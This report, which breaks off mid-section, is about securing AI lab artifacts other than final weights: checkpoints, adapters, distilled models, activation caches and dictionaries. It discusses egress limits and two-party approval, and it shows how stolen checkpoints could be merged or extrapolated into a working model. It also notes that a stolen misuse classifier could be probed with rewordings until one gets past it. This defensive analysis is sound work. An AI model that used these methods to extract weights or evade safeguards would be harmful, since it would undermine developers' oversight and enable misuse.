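# Which model artifacts besides final weights need protection inside AI labs

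## What an AI laboratory stores besides the final weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to respond to inputs. Companies that build the most capable models keep the finished weights under their strictest controls. But training, running and studying a model also leave many other files on a company's servers. These files, called artifacts in this report, include earlier copies of the weights, altered copies, small add-ons, smaller models that learned from the large one, and records of the large model's internal computation. Some artifacts might be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished weights, while others are of little use without them.

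### Weights, layers and activations

A large language model predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be many thousands long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from neighbouring tokens, multiplies the vectors by matrices (large tables of numbers), and passes the resulting vectors to the next layer. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software uses these scores to pick the next token.

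The numbers in the matrices are the weights. With most of the detail left out, one step inside a layer looks like this:

$$y = f(Wx)$$

Here *x* is the input vector, *W* is a matrix of weights, *f* is a simple fixed function and *y* is the output vector. *W* stays the same whatever the user types, but *x* and *y*, which are the model's activations, change with every token. Activations are therefore a record of how the model processed one particular text.

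Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, which for practical purposes means the number of weights. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights would take up one terabyte (TB) at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, or 2 TB at 16 bits.

### One model from pre-training to release

Training begins with pre-training, in which the laboratory feeds the model an enormous quantity of text. At each step, an algorithm called the optimizer slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions of the next token. A run can last for months on thousands of chips. Chips fail, and training sometimes goes wrong in ways that nobody notices for days, so engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

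Restarting a training run properly requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. For Adam, the best-known optimizer, this state consists of two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the signals used to decide which way to adjust the weight) and one of their squares. Adam uses both to set the size of the next adjustment. At 32 bits each, the averages add 8 bytes per weight, or 8 TB for the invented model, on top of 2 TB for a 16-bit copy of the weights. Some training set-ups also save a 32-bit copy of the weights, which adds another 4 TB.

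Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples and on rewards for good answers, turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The base model for a round of fine-tuning is the model before that round.

Laboratories usually go on to make other models from the original by further training, by compression or by merging (averaging the weights of several models). Each complete model made this way is a variant. In the inventory at the end of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed a range of models besides its main commercial ones: Claude Gov, a line with extra training for national security customers and fewer refusals; models that Anthropic or its customers had fine-tuned; internal models that produce training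 data or score answers for reinforcement learning; and small models that detect misuse. The report also assesses a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. The 8-bit file that the invented laboratory releases is technically a variant too, since it is a compressed copy of the 16-bit original.

Storing a full copy of the model for every purpose wastes space, and adapters are the usual way to avoid this. In the common low-rank method, engineers leave a weight matrix *W* unchanged and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 16,384 by 16,384, it holds about 268 million numbers. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the pair holds about 524,000 numbers, one for every 512 in *W*. At that ratio, an adapter for a trillion weights has roughly 2 billion numbers, which take up 4 GB at 16 bits each. The adapter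 changes the base model's behaviour and does nothing without that model.

Distillation produces a whole model. A large teacher model writes answers to many prompts, and the laboratory trains a smaller student model to imitate them. A student with 50 billion parameters takes up 50 GB at 8 bits per parameter. If the laboratory keeps the teacher's answers, they are an artifact too. Ten billion tokens of English text, at about four bytes a token, take up 40 GB.

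Researchers studying how the model works also store activation caches, which are collections of activations saved while the model processes text. If each token has a vector of 16,384 numbers at a given layer, that vector takes up about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A billion tokens take up 33 TB for one layer, and the model may have about a hundred layers. The raw vectors are hard to interpret, so researchers often train a sparse dictionary on them. This is a large set of directions, called features, chosen so that a combination of a few approximates any one vector. A typical dictionary has one matrix that turns a vector into feature strengths and a second that turns the strengths back into a vector. With a million features, the two matrices hold about 33 billion numbers, or 66 GB at 16 bits per number.

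### Why the final weights get the strictest controls

People who use a model through its developer's service are subject to the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, that the company switched on in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. On the service side, these include classifiers, which are separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous material. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines avoids both the classifiers and the monitoring. The stolen model would still refuse some requests because of its fine-tuning, but Anthropic thinks that anyone free to fine-tune it further could probably remove those refusals easily. The company worried most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where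 it expected the danger to come from long, repeated exchanges, which anyone with the weights could have.

There is also an economic argument, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation. Finished weights embody the data, computing and know-how that went into training, and a thief gets all of it without paying. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy over 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, but RAND thought the thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

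Theft is usually irreversible, because nobody can recall a file that has spread. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models at the time had leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the same 2024 work. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop:

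- SL1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who launch crude attacks at everyone at once.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top nations can mount more than a hundred times a year.
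- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. In 2024, RAND judged that companies could not yet achieve SL5 and expected that they would need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

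RAND's first study covered weights and deliberately left out code, architecture and training data. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research know-how, which is held in code, documents and people's heads and can be given away in a brief conversation. Adapters and activation caches differ from both the finished model and know-how. They are files, so a laboratory can decide where to keep them and who may open them. Those decisions matter because the first study's 38 ways of attacking a laboratory to get its weights include finding an additional copy in a less secure place, where defences around the main copy don't help.

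### Second-party approval and egress limits

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures consist of more than a hundred new security controls, two of which are important for protecting artifacts. The controls are designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically.

The first, which Anthropic calls two-party control, requires employees who need access to model weights to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs a colleague's approval, and most of the time few accounts have any access to steal. Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* already proposed in July 2023 that nobody should have standing access to critical systems.

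The second control is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a secure environment in a given time. It works because the weights are much larger than the text answers sent to users. A thief who tries to send a file of a terabyte or more through a limited connection needs a long time and produces unusual traffic, so security staff can cut the connection. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It expected eventually to set them low enough that even a thief who controlled much of its network would have great difficulty getting the weights out unnoticed.

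RAND reported a heated debate among its experts about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The answer must depend partly on what other data has to cross the boundary. A narrow connection is enough for a service that sends out text, but not for a research team that wants to copy 33 TB of activations to another cluster.

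Anthropic has since widened these controls. In its February 2026 risk report, it said that second-person approval covered weights "and other sensitive resources". It did not name those resources there and redacted part of the accompanying note, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include checkpoints or activation caches. It also listed hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and technical blocks on writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

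In March 2026 a non-profit task force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what RAND's top security level would require. The draft would require all work that needs direct access to the weights, including fine-tuning and research on the model's internals, to take place in isolated "weight enclaves", with hardware that limits how much data can flow out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that where it isn't, a laboratory needs some other control.

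Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety targets, records that in May 2026 the company postponed a study of isolated networks and doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. According to its updated roadmap, by October 19, 2026, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, though without focusing on matching physical security. It planned to run some models for inference (ordinary use, as opposed to training) in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, which defends more against tampering than theft.

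### The files side by side

The figures below are for the invented model and follow from the assumptions above. A real laboratory's files could easily be several times larger or smaller. "Runs by itself" means that the file can produce text with only standard software and enough chips.

| Artifact | Rough size | Runs by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, 8 bits | 1 TB | Yes |
| Checkpoint, weights only, 16 bits | 2 TB | Yes |
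| Optimizer state for that checkpoint | 8 TB | No |
| Fine-tuned variant, 8 bits | 1 TB | Yes |
| Variant compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | Yes |
| Adapter | 4 GB | No, it needs its base model |
| Student with 50 billion parameters, 8 bits | 50 GB | Yes |
| Stored teacher answers, 10 billion tokens | 40 GB | No |
| Activation cache, one layer, 1 billion tokens | 33 TB | No |
| Sparse dictionary, one layer, 1 million features | 66 GB | No |

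A file's size is a poor guide to its sensitivity. The largest file in the table cannot generate text, while the student model is a working model at one-twentieth the size of the final weights. An egress limit set for a 1 TB file protects the student model far less, because it could be copied out in one-twentieth of the time. Second-party approval works regardless of file size, but each request takes up a colleague's attention, and researchers may open caches and dictionaries many times a day. Applying every control to every file would slow down much of a laboratory's research, including safety research, so the laboratory has to decide which files need the same controls as the 1 TB file.

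## Two tests: what an artifact can do, and what can be rebuilt from it

A laboratory can judge most of these files by two tests. The capability test measures how capable a model a thief could run using the file. The reconstructability test measures how much of the protected model (the one whose final weights the laboratory guards most strictly) the thief could rebuild from it. A file that comes close to the final weights on either test needs controls similar to those on the weights. Files are harder to judge when their result depends on what else the thief has.

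### What the artifact can do

The capability test measures the artifact's performance both as it stands and after further training cheap enough for a thief to afford.

The two tests can give very different results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a model after its initial training. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper measures each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. The gain was above 5 for most of the techniques. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, the extra training used about 0.31% of the original compute. The gain was over 3,900 at following instructions, though there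 was none on many other language benchmarks. The base model would have seemed a poor assistant when tested alone, but a thief could have turned it into a good one for a small fraction of the original training cost.

Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The techniques also date from 2023 or earlier, and many help only in a narrow domain, though that is enough to matter if the domain is dangerous.

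The decision to protect an artifact should therefore depend on what it can do after further training, because a thief can choose to train a stolen file further. Evaluators of finished models already reason this way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to match the abilities of likely misusers when they test a model, for example by fine-tuning it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that equips the version it tests with the tools a particular attacker might add. The assessment gave that developer only 25% for explaining how it accounts for such enhancements.

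"Cheap" needs a limit, since with enough money a thief could start from an empty file. A fixed share of the protected model's training cost works better as a limit than the attacker's budget. One percent of the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4 is $780,000, which is within reach of the criminal syndicates RAND describes as spending up to $1 million on an operation. RAND describes the most capable states as spending up to $1 billion on their top priorities. That is enough to train a model from scratch, so a limit based on their budget would make every file look dangerous.

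Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety buffer, with protections starting somewhat below the capability level considered hazardous, in case someone later finds a better technique. The argument for a buffer is stronger for stolen files than for a model offered as a service, because a company can withdraw the service.

### What a thief can rebuild

Some artifacts have no capability of their own but can still help a thief rebuild the protected model. For example, a thief can train a student model on a 40 GB file of the teacher model's answers, even though the file itself cannot generate text. The capability test misses such artifacts, so the laboratory also has to ask what someone could rebuild from them.

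Rebuilding can mean exact recovery, in which the thief computes the protected weights from other artifacts, or functional recovery, in which the thief builds a different model that performs about as well.

The distinction comes from research on outsiders who copy a model by sending it queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, showed why such an outsider cannot determine the exact weights of many common networks. Suppose that a network multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second weight *v*. For any positive number *c*,

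$$v \cdot \max(0,\, wx) = \frac{v}{c} \cdot \max(0,\, cwx)$$

The two sides contain different weights but give the same output for every input. Reordering the neurons inside a layer also changes the file without changing the behaviour. So someone who has only inputs and outputs can at best recover one of many networks that behave identically.

Jagielski and colleagues ranked the more realistic goals by difficulty. The hardest is a copy that gives the same output on every input. An easier goal is a copy that usually agrees with the original, mistakes included, on the inputs the attacker cares about. The easiest is a model that is right as often as the original, whether or not it makes the same mistakes. Functional recovery corresponds to this last goal, which is all that most thieves would need.

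Researchers can also measure how closely a copy matches the original model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) defines two models as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. It separately reports the largest error in any weight, since a copy can match the original's outputs even if its weights differ.

Functional recovery can be much easier than recovering exact weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who infers weights from a chip's power consumption, with no measurement noise. For an image classifier with about 550,000 weights, 5,000 measurements produced a copy about as accurate as the original, whereas recovering exact weights from even simple networks could take more than 150,000. With a larger classifier, the copy matched the original's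 92.78% accuracy despite many wrong weights in its second-to-last layer. Some of those weights were only ever multiplied by zero, so the attacker could not infer them, but their values did not affect the output.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for language models with billions of parameters, which somewhat reduces the concern about outsiders. But a thief with a lab's internal files can sometimes compute a base model from several fine-tuned ones, or a layer's weights from its stored activations.

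For misuse, a functional copy is about as bad as an exact one if it performs as well on the dangerous tasks, not just on general benchmarks. Exact recovery matters more if the thief also has adapters or dictionaries, which fit one particular set of weights. If a functional copy has its neurons in a different order, an adapter made for the original will change the wrong neurons.

### Artifacts that need a missing part

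An adapter on its own fails both tests completely, but attached to its base model, it may supply everything that separates the base from the finished product. An artifact is dependent in this sense when it is worthless alone but valuable to someone who holds the missing part. Optimizer state is dependent on its checkpoint, and a sparse dictionary is dependent on the model whose activations it describes.

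A dependent artifact's usefulness to a thief depends as much on what else the thief has as on the file itself. A laboratory has to judge such an artifact by asking who might already have the other part, and the answer changes when something leaks or a company publishes a model. An adapter for a publicly available base model is, in effect, a complete model from the day the laboratory makes it, because anyone can get the base model.

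### A rough measure of what a thief saves

A simple ratio helps with thinking about all of this:

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of reaching the protected capability with the artifact}}{\text{cost of reaching it without the artifact}}$$

The cost without the artifact is calculated from the best model that anyone can download, because a sensible thief would start there rather than from scratch. A saving of 0 means the artifact doesn't help, and a saving of 1 means it eliminates the cost. This measure is similar to Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 on a benchmark is a saving of 0.8 on that benchmark, ignoring the cost of the enhancement itself.

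Suppose a rival starting from the best public model would need $200 million to match the protected one. The thief might steal a checkpoint from late in pre-training, then spend $2 million to finish pre-training and another $10 million on fine-tuning. Or he might steal an adapter that holds all of the fine-tuning, or a sparse dictionary trained on the base model. Then suppose the base model leaks, so that everyone can start from it and needs only the fine-tuning. All these costs are invented, and the dictionary's are little more than guesses.

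| Stolen artifact | Cost while the base model is secret | Saving | Cost after the base model leaks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | – | $10 million | – |
| Late checkpoint | $12 million | 0.94 | $10 million | 0 |
| Adapter | $200 million | 0 | $0.1 million | 0.99 |
| Sparse dictionary | $199 million | 0.005 | $9 million | 0.10 |

The leak reverses the files' order of value, even though the files themselves haven't changed. The checkpoint was the most valuable of them and is now redundant. The adapter was useless to a thief before the leak, but it is now almost the only thing the thief still lacks.

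Progress in public models has a similar but slower effect. If a better open model cut the rival's starting cost from $200 million to $20 million, the checkpoint's saving would fall from 0.94 to 0.4. Once the protected model is itself public, the checkpoint saves the rival nothing. RAND likewise says that securing particular copies of a published model has no value.

The ratio can mislead in at least two ways. First, it hides absolute sums. The adapter's 0.99 after the leak represents a saving of $9.9 million, far less than the $188 million that the checkpoint saved before the leak. Second, it makes large differences in the remaining cost look small when values are near 1. While everything is secret, stealing the base model alone gives a saving of 0.95 and leaves $10 million to pay. Stealing the adapter as well gives 0.9995 and leaves $100,000, which many more people can afford. A laboratory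 should write down the remaining cost next to the ratio and remember that real estimates of either cost could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Hard cases

The lower half of a model's layers has no capability by itself, because it turns tokens into vectors but cannot turn those vectors into text. It can still help an attacker rebuild the model. Qaiss and colleagues could not fully recover a 21-layer image classifier, even with 200,000 simulated measurements and over $5,000 of computing, so they tested what an attacker could do with only the lower layers. They kept those layers, reset the rest to new starting values and retrained. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

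That experiment used image classifiers with 8 to 21 layers and at most 50,000 training images, so it gives no figure for a language model with a hundred layers. It also didn't test what a thief could do with only the upper half. But it is a good reason not to assume that half a model is worth half as much as the whole, or worth nothing. Until someone has tried to complete the model from the half, the cautious course is to guard that half as carefully as the whole. A thief could plausibly get only part of a large model, because its checkpoint is commonly split into many files.

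Encrypted weights, with the key stored on another system, are an extreme case of dependence. If the encryption is sound, a thief without the key learns only the file's size, so the file scores zero on both tests, but a thief who also has the key can recover the weights exactly. Secrecy therefore depends mostly on protecting the key, which may be only 32 bytes long. No egress limit would stop something that small, and a person could copy it onto paper.

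The encrypted file still needs some protection, because a thief can keep it until they get the key. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends changing keys when a model moves from training to serving. This limits how many copies one stolen key can open, but the old key still opens any copy stolen before the change.

Scrambling is much weaker than encryption. Some developers scramble the weights of models that run on users' devices, using lightweight transformations that still let the model run. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack called Collapse on such schemes. In tests on BERT-Base, a small language model, Collapse reversed each stage of the scrambling with a success rate of about 100%. A lab should protect scrambled weights as carefully as unscrambled ones.

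Files that look harmless individually can reveal a secret together. In an example from cryptography, a lab generates nine files of random bits, each as large as the model, and makes a tenth by flipping each bit of the model wherever an odd number of the random files have a 1. Any nine of the ten files are pure noise, but all ten together are enough to recover the exact weights.

So testing files one at a time cannot be enough, however careful the tests are. Testing every combination is also impractical, because ten files have 1,023 possible combinations and a hundred have more than 10<sup>30</sup>. A lab can instead test the sets of files that one person, account or program can open, starting with files from the same model. An employee with access to every adapter should perhaps not also have access to the base model, even if each permission looks reasonable on its own.

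### Reasons for protection outside both tests

An artifact that does badly on both tests can still contain private data, as activations do. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains how an attacker can train a small decoder to turn intercepted activations back into the user's words. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) measured this kind of reconstruction in models split between a client and a server. When the client's layers were public and the model was split at depth six, the attack recovered 94.20% of the tokens from activations alone, and 13.71% of the documents word for word. Blending the activations with decoys cut word-for-word recovery to at most 1.48% of documents, but attackers still recovered at least 83% of the tokens and between 48% and 66% of the marked names. Recovery at these rates would justify strict controls on cached activations from customer conversations, even if the model were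 public.

Artifacts may also disclose training methods. Configuration files and logs can show how a laboratory trained its model, and RAND notes that the weights themselves can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A stolen method lowers the cost of matching the protected model. The saving ratio includes that part of the loss, but not the later models that the thief could improve with the same method. RAND calls this a "generative advantage", as opposed to the immediate capability gained from stolen weights. Using it requires computing power, data and engineers, but a thief without them could sell the method to someone who has them.

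RAND's answer is a second scale of five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level assumes the corresponding protection for weights and adds measures for know-how:

- ISL1 adds little, mainly better monitoring of important devices.
- ISL2 restricts sensitive research to the teams that need it.
- ISL3 introduces formal sensitivity labels and named compartments, with monitoring of what passes between them.
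- ISL4 separates compartments by encryption, so that no single insider can reach a complete set of insights.
- ISL5 moves the most sensitive work into isolated, hardened facilities and bars staff from belonging to more than one of the top compartments.

The ISL4 rule addresses the problem of the ten files as it applies to knowledge. RAND doesn't say which insights should get which level, and it accepts that a company might reasonably aim for level four for its weights but only level two for its insights. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth the lost productivity. An artifact such as a training log may therefore need a level on both the weights scale and the insights scale.

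A third reason is that some files reveal defences. A small model that detects misuse would score close to zero on both tests, yet a thief could privately try thousands of rewordings against it until one gets past. Similarly, Qaiss and colleagues found that misleading images designed on a partial copy of an image classifier fooled the original more often when the copy contained more of the original's layers. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU code's chapter on safety and security, accounts for this risk by letting companies cut from their published summaries anything that would undermine their safeguards.

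Finally, an attacker may want to change a file instead of copying it. Altering a few gigabytes in an adapter could change how a deployed model behaves, and an altered checkpoint could pass a hidden flaw to every model trained from it. Secrecy does not prevent tampering, and even a public model needs protection once a laboratory builds on its own stored copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends that laboratories sign model artifacts and check the signatures before deployment. A signature is a short code computed from the file with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit. The check takes little enough computation that laboratories can apply it to every file in the inventory, whatever the file's result on the two tests.

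## Intermediate checkpoints and the state needed to resume training

A checkpoint is the artifact most like the final weights. It has the same layout and usually the same size, and the same software can run it. Its value to a thief depends mostly on when the lab saved it, which could be early in pre-training, late in pre-training, after the base model is finished but before any safety training, or midway through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the lab rewards the model for good answers. Several checkpoints together can be worth more than the best one alone.

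### Early and late pre-training

Engineers follow pre-training by watching the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and engineers average this over a large amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

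$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. The researchers also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its second and third terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so its predicted loss is about 1.937.

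All checkpoints from one run have the same *N*, so only the third term changes between them. It is 0.311 after 10% of the tokens, about 0.15 above its final value, and falls to 0.174 after 80%, about 0.01 above. The table also includes a hypothetical run of the same model on ten times as many tokens.

| Share of the run completed | Extra loss, 1.4 trillion tokens | Extra loss, 14 trillion tokens | Compute still to pay |
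|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.148 | 0.078 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.018 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.011 | 0.006 | 20% |

An extra loss of 0.011 means the finished model typically gives the right token about 1% more probability than the checkpoint does. An extra loss of 0.148 means about 16% more. Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and the same training compute, has a loss 0.057 higher than Chinchilla's according to the formula. Chinchilla beat it by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A checkpoint from about 35% of the way through Chinchilla's run would have had roughly Gopher's loss.

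On this estimate, a thief with the 80% checkpoint has nearly the whole base model and can skip the last fifth of training. That checkpoint is close to the final weights on both tests, at least for pre-training. A thief with the 10% checkpoint has a much weaker model and would have to pay for the other 90% of the run to finish it, far above the limit suggested earlier for "cheap" improvements, which was 1% of training cost.

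The percentage of a run completed can be a misleading measure of how early a checkpoint is, though. Many developers now train a model on far more tokens than the formula's optimum for its size, because a small model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In the hypothetical longer run, the 10% checkpoint has been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it the same loss as the finished Chinchilla. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), so a checkpoint a tenth of the way through had been trained on 2.5 trillion. A laboratory should decide what counts as "early" by the number of training tokens and the model's performance, not by a percentage.

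### How far to trust the loss estimate

The formula is a historical fit, and its constants are doubtful. For a model with 67 billion parameters, it gives a recommended 4.1 trillion training tokens, while another method in the same paper gives 1.7 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter holds at every scale only if the two exponents are nearly equal, and 0.34 and 0.28 are not very close. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and tested it on larger ones, with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. For a current frontier model, the table gives only a rough idea of the differences.

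Lower loss also doesn't always mean greater capability. In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a 16.3-billion-parameter model. The version with the higher loss (0.697 against 0.675) had the higher benchmark average (63.95 against 62.67). Neither measure is a good guide to a particular dangerous skill, which a laboratory has to test directly.

A third problem is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers often keep it high for most of the run and then lower it so that the weights settle. The formula describes models whose developers have finished lowering the learning rate, so an earlier checkpoint does worse than the formula predicts for its number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found a clear loss of performance when the planned learning rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual training.

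This gap gives little protection, because thieves can lower the learning rate themselves. Tian and colleagues lowered it at several points in a long run, using 100 billion tokens each time. For a checkpoint that had already seen 10 trillion tokens, that adds 1% more training.

### Merging several checkpoints

A thief with several checkpoints may not need even that 1%, because averaging them has much the same effect. Suppose he has four checkpoints, θ₁ to θ₄, saved at equal intervals while the learning rate was constant, and *G*₁, *G*₂ and *G*₃ are the total updates that training subtracted from the weights between one checkpoint and the next. Then

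$$\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3+\theta_4}{4} = \theta_1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}G_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}G_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}G_3\right)$$

The average contains three-quarters of the first update but only a quarter of the last. A falling learning rate would have shrunk the later updates in roughly the same way. (Real updates would also have changed along the way, so the two are not identical.)

Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tested checkpoint averaging in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*. They took a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and trained two copies on another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and one at a falling rate. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints performed much better than both copies at first and about as well as the falling-rate copy later. For a 100-billion-parameter model, averaging raised the score on HumanEval,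 a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6.

Li and colleagues usually merged ten checkpoints. Two may already give a thief most of the benefit. Tian and colleagues took checkpoints from a single stretch of 80 billion tokens and got these average scores:

| Checkpoints merged | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.33 |
| 2 | 62.77 |
| 4 | 63.36 |
| 8 | 63.78 |
| 16 | 63.63 |

The second file added 2.4 points, and the next six together added 1.0. In the same project, a conventional run that lowered the learning rate over 400 billion tokens scored 62.67, so two files from the constant-rate phase did about as well as a finished run.

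Merging matters less to a thief who plans to keep training. When Li and colleagues continued pre-training from a merged model, it ended at about the same level as a model that started from ordinary weights. Tian and colleagues, though, found that an advantage of about one point remained after fine-tuning (64.07 against 62.90). Checkpoints from early in a run also don't merge well. At 204 billion tokens, averages of widely spaced checkpoints did worse than the latest checkpoint alone, because the weights were still changing too fast.

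Merging several checkpoints can replace the end of a learning-rate schedule, but it can't supply what the model would have learned from text it hasn't seen. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) got slightly further by extrapolating. They computed a series of merged models, found the main direction in which the merged weights were moving, and pushed the latest ones further that way until the loss stopped falling. This beat ordinary merging on models of 124 million to 2 billion parameters and improved the accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter model. But it worked only on checkpoints from late in training, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a thief could turn early checkpoints into a finished frontier model.

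The risk is greater when a laboratory merges checkpoints to make its own model. The base model that Nvidia selected for the later stages of Nemotron 3 Super's training was a merge of checkpoints from a window of 500 billion tokens. Anyone who had all the checkpoints in such a merge, and knew the weight given to each, could compute the base model exactly as a weighted sum. The checkpoints therefore need the same protection as the base model, because keeping them on an ordinary research cluster after the merge in effect leaves a second copy of the model there.

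### The finished base model before safety training

A finished base model lacks only post-training, so its value to a thief depends on how cheaply the thief can do that training.

Davidson and colleagues found in a 2023 review that some cheap enhancements were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute. Zheng, Wang and colleagues measured a gain more directly on an open model in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024). They used four GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers. Its length-corrected score in comparisons with GPT-4's answers rose from 8.7% to 17.3%. The model had already learned from examples how to follow instructions, so this gain is only part of the difference between the final model and its base model.

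Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained base models with reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. After 500 steps on maths problems, the average score of a model with 8 billion parameters on six maths benchmarks rose from 30.8 to 47.1. The score of a model half its size rose from 26.2 to 42.3, well above the larger model's score before this training.

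Wei and colleagues also cite earlier findings that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, by making successful lines of reasoning more likely. If that holds for frontier models, most of the capability is in the base model before fine-tuning starts. It may not hold completely, because the evidence comes from small models tested on maths. Frontier laboratories spend far more on this stage, including on skills such as long programming tasks that a thief could not reproduce with 500 steps of maths training. A thief could therefore achieve at least the gains from this short training, but the result might still fall well short of the finished product.

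The base model is easier to misuse than the final model in one respect, because it has no trained refusals for a thief to remove. Its pre-training data may have included some examples of refusals, but labs should not rely on those as a safeguard. Labs should guard the base model as strictly as the final weights from the day pre-training ends, and preferably earlier, since late checkpoints are almost as capable.

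### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

Every full checkpoint saved during reinforcement learning has the base model's capability plus some of what the later training adds, so it warrants at least the base model's controls. If the laboratory trains refusals after reasoning, a checkpoint saved between the two stages could reason nearly as well as the final model but refuse much less.

A thief with an early RL checkpoint can sometimes guess where the training was heading. The simplest method needs two files. If θ₀ is the model before a stage of training and θ₁ is the model partway through, he computes

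$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

and tries several values of α, the distance to go beyond θ₁. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough.

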